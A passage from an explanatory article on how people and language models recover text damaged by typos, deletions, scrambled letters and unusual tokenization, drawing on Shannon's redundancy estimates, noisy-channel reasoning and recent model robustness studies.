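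In another version, the subject kept guessing until each character was right. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five. Longer context helped. With no preceding text, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. In samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, the subject's first guess was right 51% of the time with four characters known and 80% with a hundred. Guessing backwards from the text that followed felt much harder but worked almost as well, with 66 correct first guesses compared with 70 forwards. This is encouraging for repairing gaps, which usually have text on both sides.

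Shannon converted guesses into a measure of information by imagining that the subject had an identical twin. One twin could send only the number of guesses each character took, and the other, guessing in the same order, could rebuild the passage from those numbers. The numbers therefore hold the same information as the text. Since most of them are 1, an efficient code could store them in very little space. With a hundred characters of context, the calculation gave between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character.

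If all 27 characters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Redundancy is 1 minus the actual information per character divided by this maximum, so 1.3 bits gives 73% and 0.6 bits gives 87%. Shannon estimated roughly 75%. Fano, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a similar experiment and got somewhat higher bounds, a lower bound of about 1 bit and an upper bound of 1.6 to 1.7 bits, which give a redundancy between about 65% and 79%.

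A redundancy of 75% means that an ideal code could fit the text into a quarter of the space, not that a reader could lose any three characters out of four and still understand the text. The figure is an average for ordinary prose, and more formulaic text is more redundant. In the 1950s, researchers put the redundancy of control-tower messages to a pilot landing at a familiar airport as high as 96%.

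Warehouse staff who read similar orders every day could probably predict most of the depot order too, but not the quantity. If every number from 000 to 999 is equally likely, three digits carry about 10 bits, or 3.3 bits per character, roughly three times as much as a character of prose. The more information a character adds to the message, the harder it is for a reader to restore.

### Weighing what arrived against what was likely

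Redundancy narrows the possibilities, but the reader still has to choose among them. Noisy-channel inference treats the damage as a channel that takes in an original text and puts out a received text, making each kind of error with some probability. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible original:

P(original | received) ∝ P(received | original) × P(original)

P(received | original) is the probability that the channel would turn that original into the text that arrived. P(original) is how likely the original was before anything arrived. A spelling corrector can estimate P(original) by counting words in a large collection of text, and P(received | original) by counting how often typists make each kind of mistake.

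Suppose the depot order arrives as "Send 150 units to the north dept on Friday, but not before noon." The sender may have written "depot" and the channel lost the "o", or the sender may have written "dept", short for "department". Assume the channel loses each character with a probability of 1%. Turning "depot" into "dept" requires losing the "o" and keeping the other four letters, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. Delivering "dept" intact only requires keeping four letters, which has a probability of 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. The received text is therefore 100 times as likely if the sender wrote "dept" as if the sender wrote "depot".

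Whether "dept" is the better reading depends on how often this warehouse's customers write each word.

| Share of senders who would write "depot" here | Probability that the original was "depot" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 49.7% |
| 99.9% | 91% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

At 99.9%, the odds before the message arrives are 999 to 1 in favour of "depot". Dividing by 100 leaves about 10 to 1, so a sensible reader changes "dept" to "depot", even though "dept" is correctly spelt. This is usually right, but 9% of the orders that arrive with "dept" will really mean a department, and those goods will go to the wrong place. Expectations strong enough to repair damaged text can also lead a reader to change an unusual message that arrived intact.

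The right choice also depends on how noisy the channel is. If it loses only one character in 10,000, the evidence for "dept" is 10,000 to 1, and the probability of "depot" in the 99.9% row falls from 91% to 9%, which makes "dept" the better reading. A language model that receives only the prompt can estimate the noise level only from other signs of damage in the text, and a short prompt may contain none.

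Ingels (1996), who built a spelling corrector on this principle, gives examples in which the correction depends mostly on context. In "pass me the salr please", the damaged word is one letter away from both "salt" and "sale". On a standard keyboard, "r" sits between "e" and "t", so the two slips are about equally easy to make, and only the rest of the sentence makes "salt" more likely. Correction is harder still when the error produces a real word, as in a request for the price of a Volvo "from the rear 1988". A dictionary check would accept "rear", so a program needs the context even to detect the error.

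### Marked and unmarked losses

Information theory has a standard channel model for each of substitution, erasure and deletion, in which each symbol suffers that kind of damage with probability *p*. Suppose the sender transmits "150", the channel damages one digit, and the receiver knows that there were three digits and that exactly one was damaged.

| Channel | Received | What the receiver can't tell | Possible originals, including those that start with 0 |
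|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1_0 | Which digit belongs in the blank | 10 |
| Substitution | 190 | Which digit is wrong, and what it was | 27 |
| Deletion | 10 | Where a digit is missing, and what it was | 28 |

For the deletion, the missing digit could be any of ten digits in any of three places. That makes 30 combinations, but 110 and 100 each occur twice, so there are 28 possible originals. If two digits are missing and only the "1" remains, there are 100 possible originals when blanks mark the gaps and 271 when the gaps are unmarked.

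The difference grows with the length of the text. If a text has *n* characters from an alphabet of *q*, there are *q* possible originals after one erasure and *n*(*q* − 1) + 1 after one deletion. For the depot order, which has 65 characters, and an alphabet of the 95 printable ASCII characters, there are 95 possible originals after an erasure and 6,111 after a deletion. Redundancy rules out nearly all of them in both cases, but there are many more to rule out after a deletion.

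These counts understate the harm of deletion because they assume that the receiver knows something is missing. A reader who sees "Send 10 units" has no reason to suspect a missing digit, which "Send 1_0 units" would reveal. Marking the gap can never hurt, since the receiver can always remove the mark. Knowing where the damage is also helps with substitutions. With an ideal error-correcting code, a channel that erases 10% of its bits, leaving visible gaps, can carry up to 0.9 bits of information per bit sent, while one that flips 10% of them can carry only about 0.53.

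In *Transformer-based Joint Source Channel Coding for Textual Semantic Communication*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested one system with all three kinds of damage. They trained one neural network to turn short sentences into 60 bits per token, and another to turn the received bits back into a sentence. The system returned one test sentence, "two bikes ride through a state park filled with campers and other bikers", unchanged when the channel erased or flipped 10% of the bits. But when the channel deleted 10% of the bits, the system returned a sentence about a man in a blue shirt and a black hat outside a building.

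The decoder had no way to realign the bits that followed each deletion. A system designed for deletions might do better, so the sentence may have been recoverable. The experiment shows how a decoder trained on ordinary sentences can behave when it can't use what it received. In terms of Bayes' rule, P(original) determines the output, which is a likely sentence with no connection to the one sent. Milder cases are harder to spot. After the channel erased half the bits of a sentence about an old violinist "being watched by a child", the system's output had the child chasing him.

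People also find unmarked losses difficult. Chapanis (1954) deleted letters at random from printed passages and closed the gaps. Few readers could restore more than a quarter of the missing letters in a short time. Miller and Friedman (1957) removed a larger share of the text, almost half, but told their readers that every vowel and space was missing. The most skilled readers could restore these passages with enough time and incentive.

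The two experiments differed in the readers' skill, time and motivation as well as in the kind of damage, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of knowing the rule. But the rule must have helped a great deal. Readers who knew it could be sure that only vowels and spaces were missing and that the consonants were in their original order. Applying the rule to the depot order removes 30 of the 65 characters and leaves "Snd150ntstthnrthdptnFrdy,btntbfrnn."

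Computer programs can also try to restore missing letters. One program was given a news story, with most of its vowels removed, about Chinese officials who had boarded an American surveillance plane. It restored "boarded" as "bearded" and "plane" as "plan". Both wrong words fit the surviving consonants, and the program's model of which words were likely was too weak to rule them out.

### Does the order of letters matter?

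In September 2003, a message spread across the internet claiming that, according to research at Cambridge University, the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in the right place. The message was itself scrambled in this way and was surprisingly easy to read. *The 'Cambridge email'*, a web page by reading researchers at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, traces the idea to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham. Rawlinson later wrote that randomising the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' ability to understand a text, and that one fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a full page.

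People can understand most of a text with swapped letters, but they read it more slowly. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tracked the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped. The students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. Swaps inside words lowered this to 227 (by 11%), swaps at the ends of words to 189 (26%), and swaps at the beginnings to 163 (36%). The students answered comprehension questions accurately, but half of them said they hadn't understood a few words. White, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Eye movements when reading transposed text*, also found that swapped letters disrupted reading.

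Replacing letters makes text much harder to read than moving them does. The table compares the letter swaps with results from a 1975 experiment by Rayner and Kaiser, as summarised by Rayner and colleagues. The experiments were three decades apart, so small differences between their results would mean little, but these differences are large.

| Damage | "problem" becomes | Reading time compared with normal text |
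|---|---|---|
| Inner letters swapped | probelm | 1.1 times |
| Last letters swapped | problme | 1.3 times |
| First letters swapped | rpoblem | 1.6 times |
| Inner letters replaced by similar shapes | pncblem | 2 times |
| Inner letters replaced by different shapes | prkylem | 3 times |
| First letters replaced by different shapes | fyoblem | 4 times |

Noisy-channel inference offers a simple explanation for why swapped letters are easier to understand than replaced ones. A swap keeps all the letters, and few English words share exactly the same set. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit describes a computer model of reading that works this way. Once the model has identified the letters R, E, A and D, it doesn't have to work out whether the order is "read" or "raed", because only "read" is a word. Replacing a letter removes some of the evidence for the original word and adds false evidence.

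The 2003 message was also much easier to read than most scrambled text. In the sentence claiming that the letters can be a total mess, 8 of the 15 words are intact, because words of up to three letters have too few inner letters to rearrange. Many of these, such as "the" and "and", preserve the grammar. Most of the changes to the other words move letters only a short distance and tend to keep the word's sound, as in "toatl". A news sentence on an MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit page is much harder to read, although it also keeps every first and last letter. It turns "manslaughter" into "magltheuansr", which most people will have to puzzle out.

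Order matters most when the same characters can spell something else. Swapping the middle letters of "salt" gives "slat", and if the first character can move too, "150" can become "510". Almost every rearrangement of a number is another valid number, so being able to read scrambled prose easily is no evidence that a reader could cope with scrambled quantities, dates or codes.

### When two originals fit equally well

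The vowel-free depot order ends in "nn", which could be "noon" or "nine", since both words leave the same letters when their vowels are removed. Goods could arrive at a depot from nine o'clock as plausibly as from noon, so no amount of skill or time can settle which word the sender wrote. In Bayes' rule, P(received | original) is the same for both words, so reading the message doesn't change their relative probabilities.

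The same can happen with a single wrong letter. If the destination arrives as "nouth", changing one letter gives either "north" or "south". "Mouth" is also one letter away, but it isn't a depot. If the warehouse ships equally often to both depots, and any letter is equally likely to replace any other, even a perfect reader will be right only half the time. If 70% of orders go north, always choosing "north" will be right 70% of the time and will misdirect the other 30%. More generally, no reader's average success rate can exceed the probability of the most likely original.

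Knowing more about the channel breaks some ties between possible originals. If a reader knows only that one letter of "nouth" is wrong, "north" and "south" fit equally well. But in ASCII, changing the "r" of "north" to "u" takes three bit flips, while changing the "s" of "south" to "n" takes four. If the damage came from independent bit errors at a rate of one in 1,000, "north" is about 1,000 times as likely as "south" to have produced "nouth".

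More context can break other ties, though less reliably. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit page quotes a sentence by Clive Tooth, "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could mean that the sherpas had pitons and plates, that the shapers had points and pleats, or that the seraphs had pintos and petals. In an article about Everest, the sherpas would be by far the most likely reading. But that inference would rest on what writers usually say in such articles, which is weak evidence of what a particular sender meant.

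Missing content is often an extreme case of the same problem. "Send ___ units to the north depot" fits any quantity equally well, so the reader has only past orders to go on. If nine of the customer's last ten orders were for 150 units, then 150 is a good guess, but it comes from the old orders, not this one. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models treat such a number as a guess. To know what this customer wants today, the warehouse needs another copy of the order or an answer from the sender.

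## How much character damage do models tolerate?

Some recent models can solve most school maths problems even when nearly every word is scrambled, but no model has done well when each of those words has also lost some of its letters. Zhuo and colleagues made the fullest comparison, using GSM8K, a 2021 set of maths word problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes lucky guesses rare. They damaged 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the eligible words in each problem. A word was eligible if it had at least three characters, all of them English letters, so numerals and words such as "of" and "to" were left intact.

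One test shuffled all the letters of each chosen word, including the first and last, so "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber" became "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi". The other, named "typo" in the paper, made four edits in a row to each chosen word. It deleted an inner letter, replaced a character with a lookalike or a neighbouring key, swapped two adjacent characters and inserted a random letter.

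This is far harsher than an ordinary typing mistake. The four edits might turn "depot" into "dept", "dwpt", "dpwt" and finally "dpwkt". Three of the original letters remain, mixed with two wrong ones that a reader can't reliably identify. A three-letter word keeps only one of its letters, so "not" might become "tqm".

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The DeepSeek and Qwen3 models date from 2025 and Llama 3.1 from 2024. With reasoning switched on, a model works through a problem at length before answering.

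| Model | Undamaged | 30% of words shuffled | All shuffled | Four edits in 30% of words | Four edits in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 94.4 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.3 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 69.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96.4 | 91.8 | 58.0 | 68.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 85.7 | 71.6 | 50.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 83.0 | 62.2 | 62.0 | 5.5 |
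| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 79.8 | 35.8 | 62.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 26.5 | 0.8 | 17.2 | 0.6 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning lost only 4 points when every eligible word was scrambled, but almost 20 points when 30% of the words had the four edits. Llama 3.1 70B, which scored nearly the same on undamaged prompts, lost 58 points to full scrambling. With four edits in every eligible word, no model scored above 16%.

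### Why losing letters costs more than losing order

People also find moved letters easier to read than replaced ones, probably for the same reason, because moving the letters keeps all the evidence for the word. Where the letters spell more than one word, the sentence usually shows which is meant. The letters of "north" also spell "thorn", and those of "depot" also spell "opted", but only "north depot" makes sense as a place to send 150 units. The four edits leave less evidence in each word they change, and as they change more words, less intact text remains to help the reader work out the rest.

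When Zhuo and colleagues applied each of the four edits separately, deletion did the most harm and insertion the least. No single edit lowered accuracy by more than 40%, but all four together lowered it to almost zero. Deletion may be worse than substitution here because the substitutes looked like the original letter or were next to it on the keyboard, which makes the original easier to guess. A random bit error would give less information about the original letter.

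Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, found a similar pattern with lighter damage. They tested five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, on maths, coding and multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average relative drop in accuracy.

| Typing error | Relative drop |
|---|---|
| Random letter in place of the right one | 5.9% |
| Neighbouring key in place of the right one | 5.0% |
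| Two adjacent letters swapped | 2.8% |
| Extra neighbouring key | 2.1% |
| Doubled letter | 1.4% |
| Missing space between words | 0.9% |

The four mildest errors are the ones that keep every letter.

Models can fail even when a prompt keeps every letter, if there is too much noise around the letters. When Zhuo and colleagues put one invisible character after each visible one, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning solved 88.5% of the problems, but Llama 3.1 70B solved 10.0%. With three invisible characters after each visible one, they solved 70.6% and 1.1%.

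### Does a bigger model cope better?

Larger models usually tolerate more damage, but size doesn't reliably predict tolerance. Zhuo and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. With all eligible words shuffled and reasoning turned off, the 4-billion model solved 7.1% of the problems, the 14-billion model 26.7% and the 32-billion model 62.2%.

They concluded that larger models are consistently more robust, but some of their scores contradict this. When 30% of words had four edits each, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 235-billion-parameter one by almost 12 points. The larger model uses only 22 billion of its parameters on any one token, which may be part of the reason, though it did better than the smaller model on shuffled text. The ranking of model families also varies with the type of damage. Llama 3.1 70B did badly on shuffled text, but it also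 beat Qwen3-235B without reasoning when 30% of words had four edits each.

*LANTERN* (2026) reports no clear link between size and robustness to typing errors among small and medium-sized open models. On one reasoning test, Microsoft's Phi-4 had the largest drop (9.79%), while some smaller models improved slightly. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 open models on working out what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on requests without typos, 71.8%, but typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they reduced that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. The two models are the same size, so training must matter a good deal.

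### Does reasoning help?

In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, turning on reasoning helped every model that had the option to handle four-edit damage. With 30% of words damaged, it raised Qwen3-235B's score from 50.3% to 68.4%. Reasoning also helped with shuffled text as long as some eligible words were left intact. When every eligible word was scrambled, it still helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but it lowered Qwen3-235B's score from 71.6% to 58.0% and Qwen3-30B's slightly.

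In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with much lighter damage. They changed one character in 10% of words, on four sets of questions covering reading, common sense and maths. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored about 91% on the undamaged questions with or without reasoning. Replacing characters with ones from neighbouring keys lowered its score by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. Swapping letters lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7 points, respectively.

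That comparison used only 100 questions from each set, 400 in all, so chance alone could produce a gap of several points between the two modes, and the result is suggestive at best. Hu and colleagues report that reasoning almost completely removes the harm from keyboard errors. They protected numerals and Zhu and colleagues did not, which may explain some of the disagreement, since reasoning usually can't recover a changed quantity. But that wouldn't explain why reasoning made GPT-5.4 worse.

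### Does longer text make the damage worse?

Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story about an arcade-game player before each problem, in three lengths, and tested Qwen3-30B without reasoning. With up to 70% of words shuffled, the story did not lower scores. They rose slightly, for example from 71.6% to about 77% with 30% of words shuffled. The four-edit results were similar. Zhuo and colleagues concluded that the model handles longer text under both kinds of damage.

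The figures for fully shuffled text don't support the claim about length. The model solved 40.7% of the problems without a story, but only 1.4%, 0.8% and 1.0% with the three stories. Perhaps it can't find the question when the story around it is scrambled too. The figures may also contain a mistake, because the same table gives 3.5% for undamaged problems with the middle-length story, but about 93% with the shorter and longer ones. Until someone repeats the test, the claim is safe only for text that still has a fair number of intact words.

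Invisible characters gave a more consistent result. When an invisible character followed every visible one, accuracy was 43.4% without a story and fell to 37.0%, 28.9% and 5.2% as the story grew longer.

### Lighter damage

Ordinary typing errors change one letter in an occasional word, and some studies have found that even these lower accuracy a lot. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added one typo to each selected word in questions from the MMLU exam. They swapped neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key or changed capitalisation, and left numerals alone. With typos in 5% of words, or about two words in a 40-word question, accuracy fell as follows.

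| Model | Undamaged | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI, 2024) | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano (OpenAI, 2025) | 91.3% | 86.5% |

GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when the typo rate rose from 0% to 5%, but only another 6.1 points when it rose from 5% to 75%. If misreading were the only problem, fifteen times as many typos should have done much more additional damage.

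Memorised answers could explain some of this. MMLU is old and widely copied, and a model that was trained on a question may depend on its exact wording. Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version of the exam designed to avoid questions that models were already trained on. Typos in 75% of words lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 5.8 points on MMLU-CF, compared with 13.3 points on the original. The questions are different, so the comparison isn't exact, but the remaining loss shows that memorisation doesn't explain the whole effect. Memorisation seems to matter less in maths. Hu and colleagues found that neighbouring-key typos lowered scores by 4.2 points on GSM8K and 4.1 points on GSM-Symbolic, a rebuilt version of the same task.

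In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make the errors more realistic. Their program, MULTYPO, imitates typing in 12 languages. It picks longer words more often, never selects a word's first letter, takes wrong keys from the same row of the keyboard, and swaps only letters that a trained typist would type with different hands. On average, English speakers judged 10 out of 15 of its damaged sentences natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 for a program that ignored the keyboard.

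At high damage rates, models tolerate realistic typos better than unrealistic ones. With seven typos for every ten words, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored 38.8% on maths problems damaged by MULTYPO and 12.0% on problems damaged by the cruder program. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen many realistic typos in training. At one typo per ten words, the gap was smaller on most tasks and sometimes disappeared.

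The study tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. At one typo per ten words, the relative drop in score for chat versions ranged from 3.7% for the largest Gemma models to 9.9% for the smallest. Larger OLMo models also lost less than smaller ones, but the largest and smallest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised scores but did not reduce the loss from typos.

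The effect also depended on the language. The same damage slightly raised Gemma's English score but lowered its Russian score by 11.9% and Qwen's Bengali score by 17.5%. English results may therefore overstate how much damage models tolerate in other languages.

Many people save memory by running quantized models, which store each weight in fewer bits. Ayadi and colleagues applied 15 kinds of character and word edits to trivia questions and found that 4-bit versions of Llama 3 8B performed close to the 16-bit original. For a given amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits generally did better than a smaller one at 16 bits, on both damaged and clean questions.

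They go further in their abstract, claiming that quantization improves robustness. This is true mainly of the model's uncertainty, which became a better guide to wrong answers under some compression methods. Accuracy on damaged questions held steady. They also set the damage at 4 or 16 character edits per prompt instead of a percentage. Sixteen edits could change about half of the 30 characters in "What is the capital of France?" but would be mild in a long maths problem.

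### Why the studies seem to disagree

Set side by side, the results can look contradictory.

| Study | Damage | Numerals | Task | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | One typo in 5% of words | Protected | Multiple-choice exam | Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One wrong key in 10% of words | Exposed | School maths | Llama 3.1 8B fell from 69.8% to 51.8% |
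| Zhao and colleagues | One typo per ten words | Protected | Average of five tasks | Largest Gemma models lost 3.7% of their score |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Four edits in 30% of eligible words | Protected | School maths | Llama 3.1 70B fell from 93.6% to 62.5% |

The number of edits per word strongly affects accuracy. Hu and colleagues varied it separately from the number of damaged words. Accuracy was flat until about 12% of words had an error, then fell. On GSM8K, it dropped by 30 to 40 points once every word had an error. Three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as one edit in each of 50%, although the total number of edits was similar (60 and 50 per hundred words). A reader can use the surrounding words to repair "depxot", but may get nothing from "dpwkt". A word corruption rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how badly each word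 was damaged.

Protecting numerals matters at least as much in maths. Zhu and colleagues looked at problems that four open models had solved before the damage. After character swaps in 10% of words, the models got 77% of these problems wrong when a swap had hit a numeral and 33% wrong when none had. Rearranged digits nearly always make another valid number, which helps to explain why swaps did more harm than wrong keys in their maths test, contrary to the usual pattern.

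Character damage also lowers accuracy more when it falls in text needed to solve the problem. In another test, Zhu and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to each maths problem and swapped letters either in that sentence or in an equal amount of text that the solution needed. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points in the first case and 21 points in the second.

The task also matters. Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions tend to hide damage, while in maths one misread word can spoil every later step. At one typo per ten words, MULTYPO barely affected Qwen's ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but at seven per ten it lowered Qwen's maths score from about 40% to 27%. Suresh and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder to study what typos change inside the model, found large losses on MMLU even though it is multiple-choice. Memorised answers may explain this exception.

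Smaller details of the set-up can also have a large effect. In the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues, swaps in 10% of words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a follow-up with the same model, benchmark and damage rate, the score fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%. The follow-up used 500 problems, too many for chance to explain a 26-point difference, so the prompt or the way of applying the damage probably differed. A single percentage from any of these studies is therefore a poor estimate for another system. Most of these tests also leave numerals intact, which transmission faults would not do.

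### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, Cao and colleagues asked several models to restore sentences in which every word was fully scrambled (*Unnatural Error Correction*). Only GPT-4 did this almost perfectly, removing 95% of the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to get back to the original. By 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1, a model that anyone can download, could solve 90% of the maths problems after similar scrambling. Restoring a sentence and answering a question about it are different tasks, but the ability to read heavily scrambled text has clearly spread beyond one company's best model.

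In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024), published a year after the GPT-4 result, Gan and colleagues searched for the most harmful typos. Their program picks words that matter to the question, tries different typos and keeps the one most likely to cause a wrong answer. On GSM8K, one edit lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight edits lowered it to 19.2%. They collected the damaged questions into a benchmark called R2ATA, and larger models that the search had not targeted also scored lower on it. Like the HotFlip results, these show the effect of deliberately chosen errors and are a poor guide to the effect of random ones.

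Scores on clean prompts have risen greatly since then, but the loss from light damage has fallen less than one might expect. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, wrong keys in 10% of words lowered the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by 8.0 points and that of GPT-5.4 without reasoning by 9.3 points. Swaps lowered their scores by 6.0 and 5.0 points. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the damage could alter numerals. *Brittlebench* used much heavier typos but left equations intact, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about 2% on MMLU.

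Newer models also struggle with some other writing systems. Korean combines its letters into syllable blocks, so one wrong letter changes a whole block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such errors consistently reduced accuracy more than missing spaces did, both in smaller models and in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model from 2026. There seem to be no published scores of this kind for models released in the second half of 2026.

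## How does a model read a damaged word?

A tokenizer usually splits a damaged word differently from the original. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives an example in which a tokenizer keeps "young" as one token but splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg". The first piece is a common word with an unrelated meaning, and the second contains the inserted "e" between two of the original letters. In the depot order, "depxot" might likewise become "dep", "x" and "ot", though the actual split depends on the tokenizer.

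The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. A stack of layers then updates these numbers at each position, producing hidden states. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other positions (in most chat models, only earlier ones), and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The model receives embeddings rather than letters, so it can connect "you" and "neg" with "young" only through what it learned in training about how tokens are spelt.

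### Rebuilding the word from its pieces

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the layer at which a model combines the pieces of a split word into a representation of the whole word. They split words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they checked whether the hidden state at the last piece was closer to the original word's embedding than to any other token's. The match rate peaked at more than 80% around the fifteenth layer. When they instead added a typo to each word by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, the peak was only about 40%. Both kinds of word reached the model as several tokens, so the difference must come from the misspelling.

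A model seems to assemble a word from its pieces in two steps. In the first two layers, the last piece attends unusually strongly to the pieces before it. The feed-forward networks then add information that points towards the whole word. In 85% of the words Kaplan and colleagues examined, the networks added this information before the whole word appeared in the hidden state. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes the same two steps, but it covers only ordinary words that the researchers split artificially. Models may process rare or misspelt words differently.

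A word can be present in a model's hidden states without the model using it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for use in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They gave three models clean questions split into single characters and, at the positions of a word's letters, removed the part of the hidden state that pointed towards the whole word. Accuracy dropped sharply when the removal started at an early layer, and much less when it started later. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the early layers also lowered accuracy, and fewer whole words appeared in the hidden states. This is causal evidence that the models rely on rebuilt words, at least when the spelling is correct.

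The share of words a model rebuilds is a poor guide to how well it handles character-by-character input. On an easy science test, Qwen2.5 7B rebuilt at most 54% of the words and lost 2.3 points from this input, while Llama 3.2 3B rebuilt 70% and lost 35.8 points. Llama rebuilt most of its words in later layers, where removing them made little difference, so when a model rebuilds words may matter more than how many it rebuilds.

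### How much harm do broken tokens do by themselves?

If broken tokens were the main problem, breaking up the tokens of a clean prompt should do nearly as much harm as damaging the text. Zhuo and colleagues tested this on the GSM8K maths problems. In one test they gave the models clean problems with each character as its own token, and in another they cut each word at a random point and tokenized the two halves separately. The table compares the percentage of problems solved in these tests with their results for damaged text.

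| Input | Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text, normal tokens | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| Clean text, words cut at random | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| Clean text, one character per token | 91.4 | 88.3 |
| All eligible words shuffled | 40.7 | 35.8 |
| Four edits in all eligible words | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Feeding in the text as single characters lowered Qwen's score by 2.7 points and Llama's by 5.3, while shuffling the letters lowered them by 53 and 58. For these two models, broken tokens alone account for less than a tenth of the loss from shuffling. Single characters lowered the scores of small models much more, with Qwen3-0.6B falling from 58.9% to 24.0%.

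Results also vary between models of similar size. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks with clean text.

| Model | Score kept with random splits | Score kept with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Zheng and colleagues traced this tolerance to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to answer requests. Before that stage, a model continues whatever text it receives. It treats oddly split text as misspelt and carries on in the same style, so a request for a recipe produced a reply about "haviin gauests", though the reply still showed some grasp of the request. Further training experiments suggested that the tolerance depends mainly on separating the user's turn from the model's turn, probably because this teaches the model to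 respond to a prompt without copying its style.

Unusual splits can even help. Llama 3.1 8B counted letters more accurately when it received them one at a time (73.5% against 66.5%). Its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when it received the digits grouped in threes from the right. The normal tokenizer groups digits from the left, so losing one digit can change every token in a number. For example, it splits 1234567 into "123", "456" and "7", but if the 2 is missing, it produces "134" and "567".

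In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (June 2026), Jain, Day and Can examined how this tolerance develops. "Retokenization" means splitting the same text into different valid tokens. They took versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in training and gave each the same coding problems, either retokenized or with typos. They then measured how far each change moved the hidden state at the end of the prompt from its usual value. For both kinds of change, the average shift shrank during training in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew. The model had therefore learned to treat different tokenizations of the same text similarly, though not identically, without any training aimed at this. These measurements don't show that the smaller shifts cause better answers. The remaining differences are sometimes useful, since trying several tokenizations of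 one prompt solved some problems that repeated attempts with the normal tokenization had missed.

Most of this evidence comes from English text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares answers when the same text is randomly split into tokens in different ways, and reports that models tolerate this better in some languages than in others.

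Tokenization does serious harm when it merges correct letters into the wrong tokens. Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible "A" after every character, and Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems. The model did better with two As after every character. They found that the tokenizer had often merged a single A with the real letter beside it into one token. When they forced every character to be its own token, two As no longer gave better results than one. The text was the same and only the tokenization had changed, so the merged tokens must have caused the extra harm. The "neg" in "youneg" is a merged token of the same kind.

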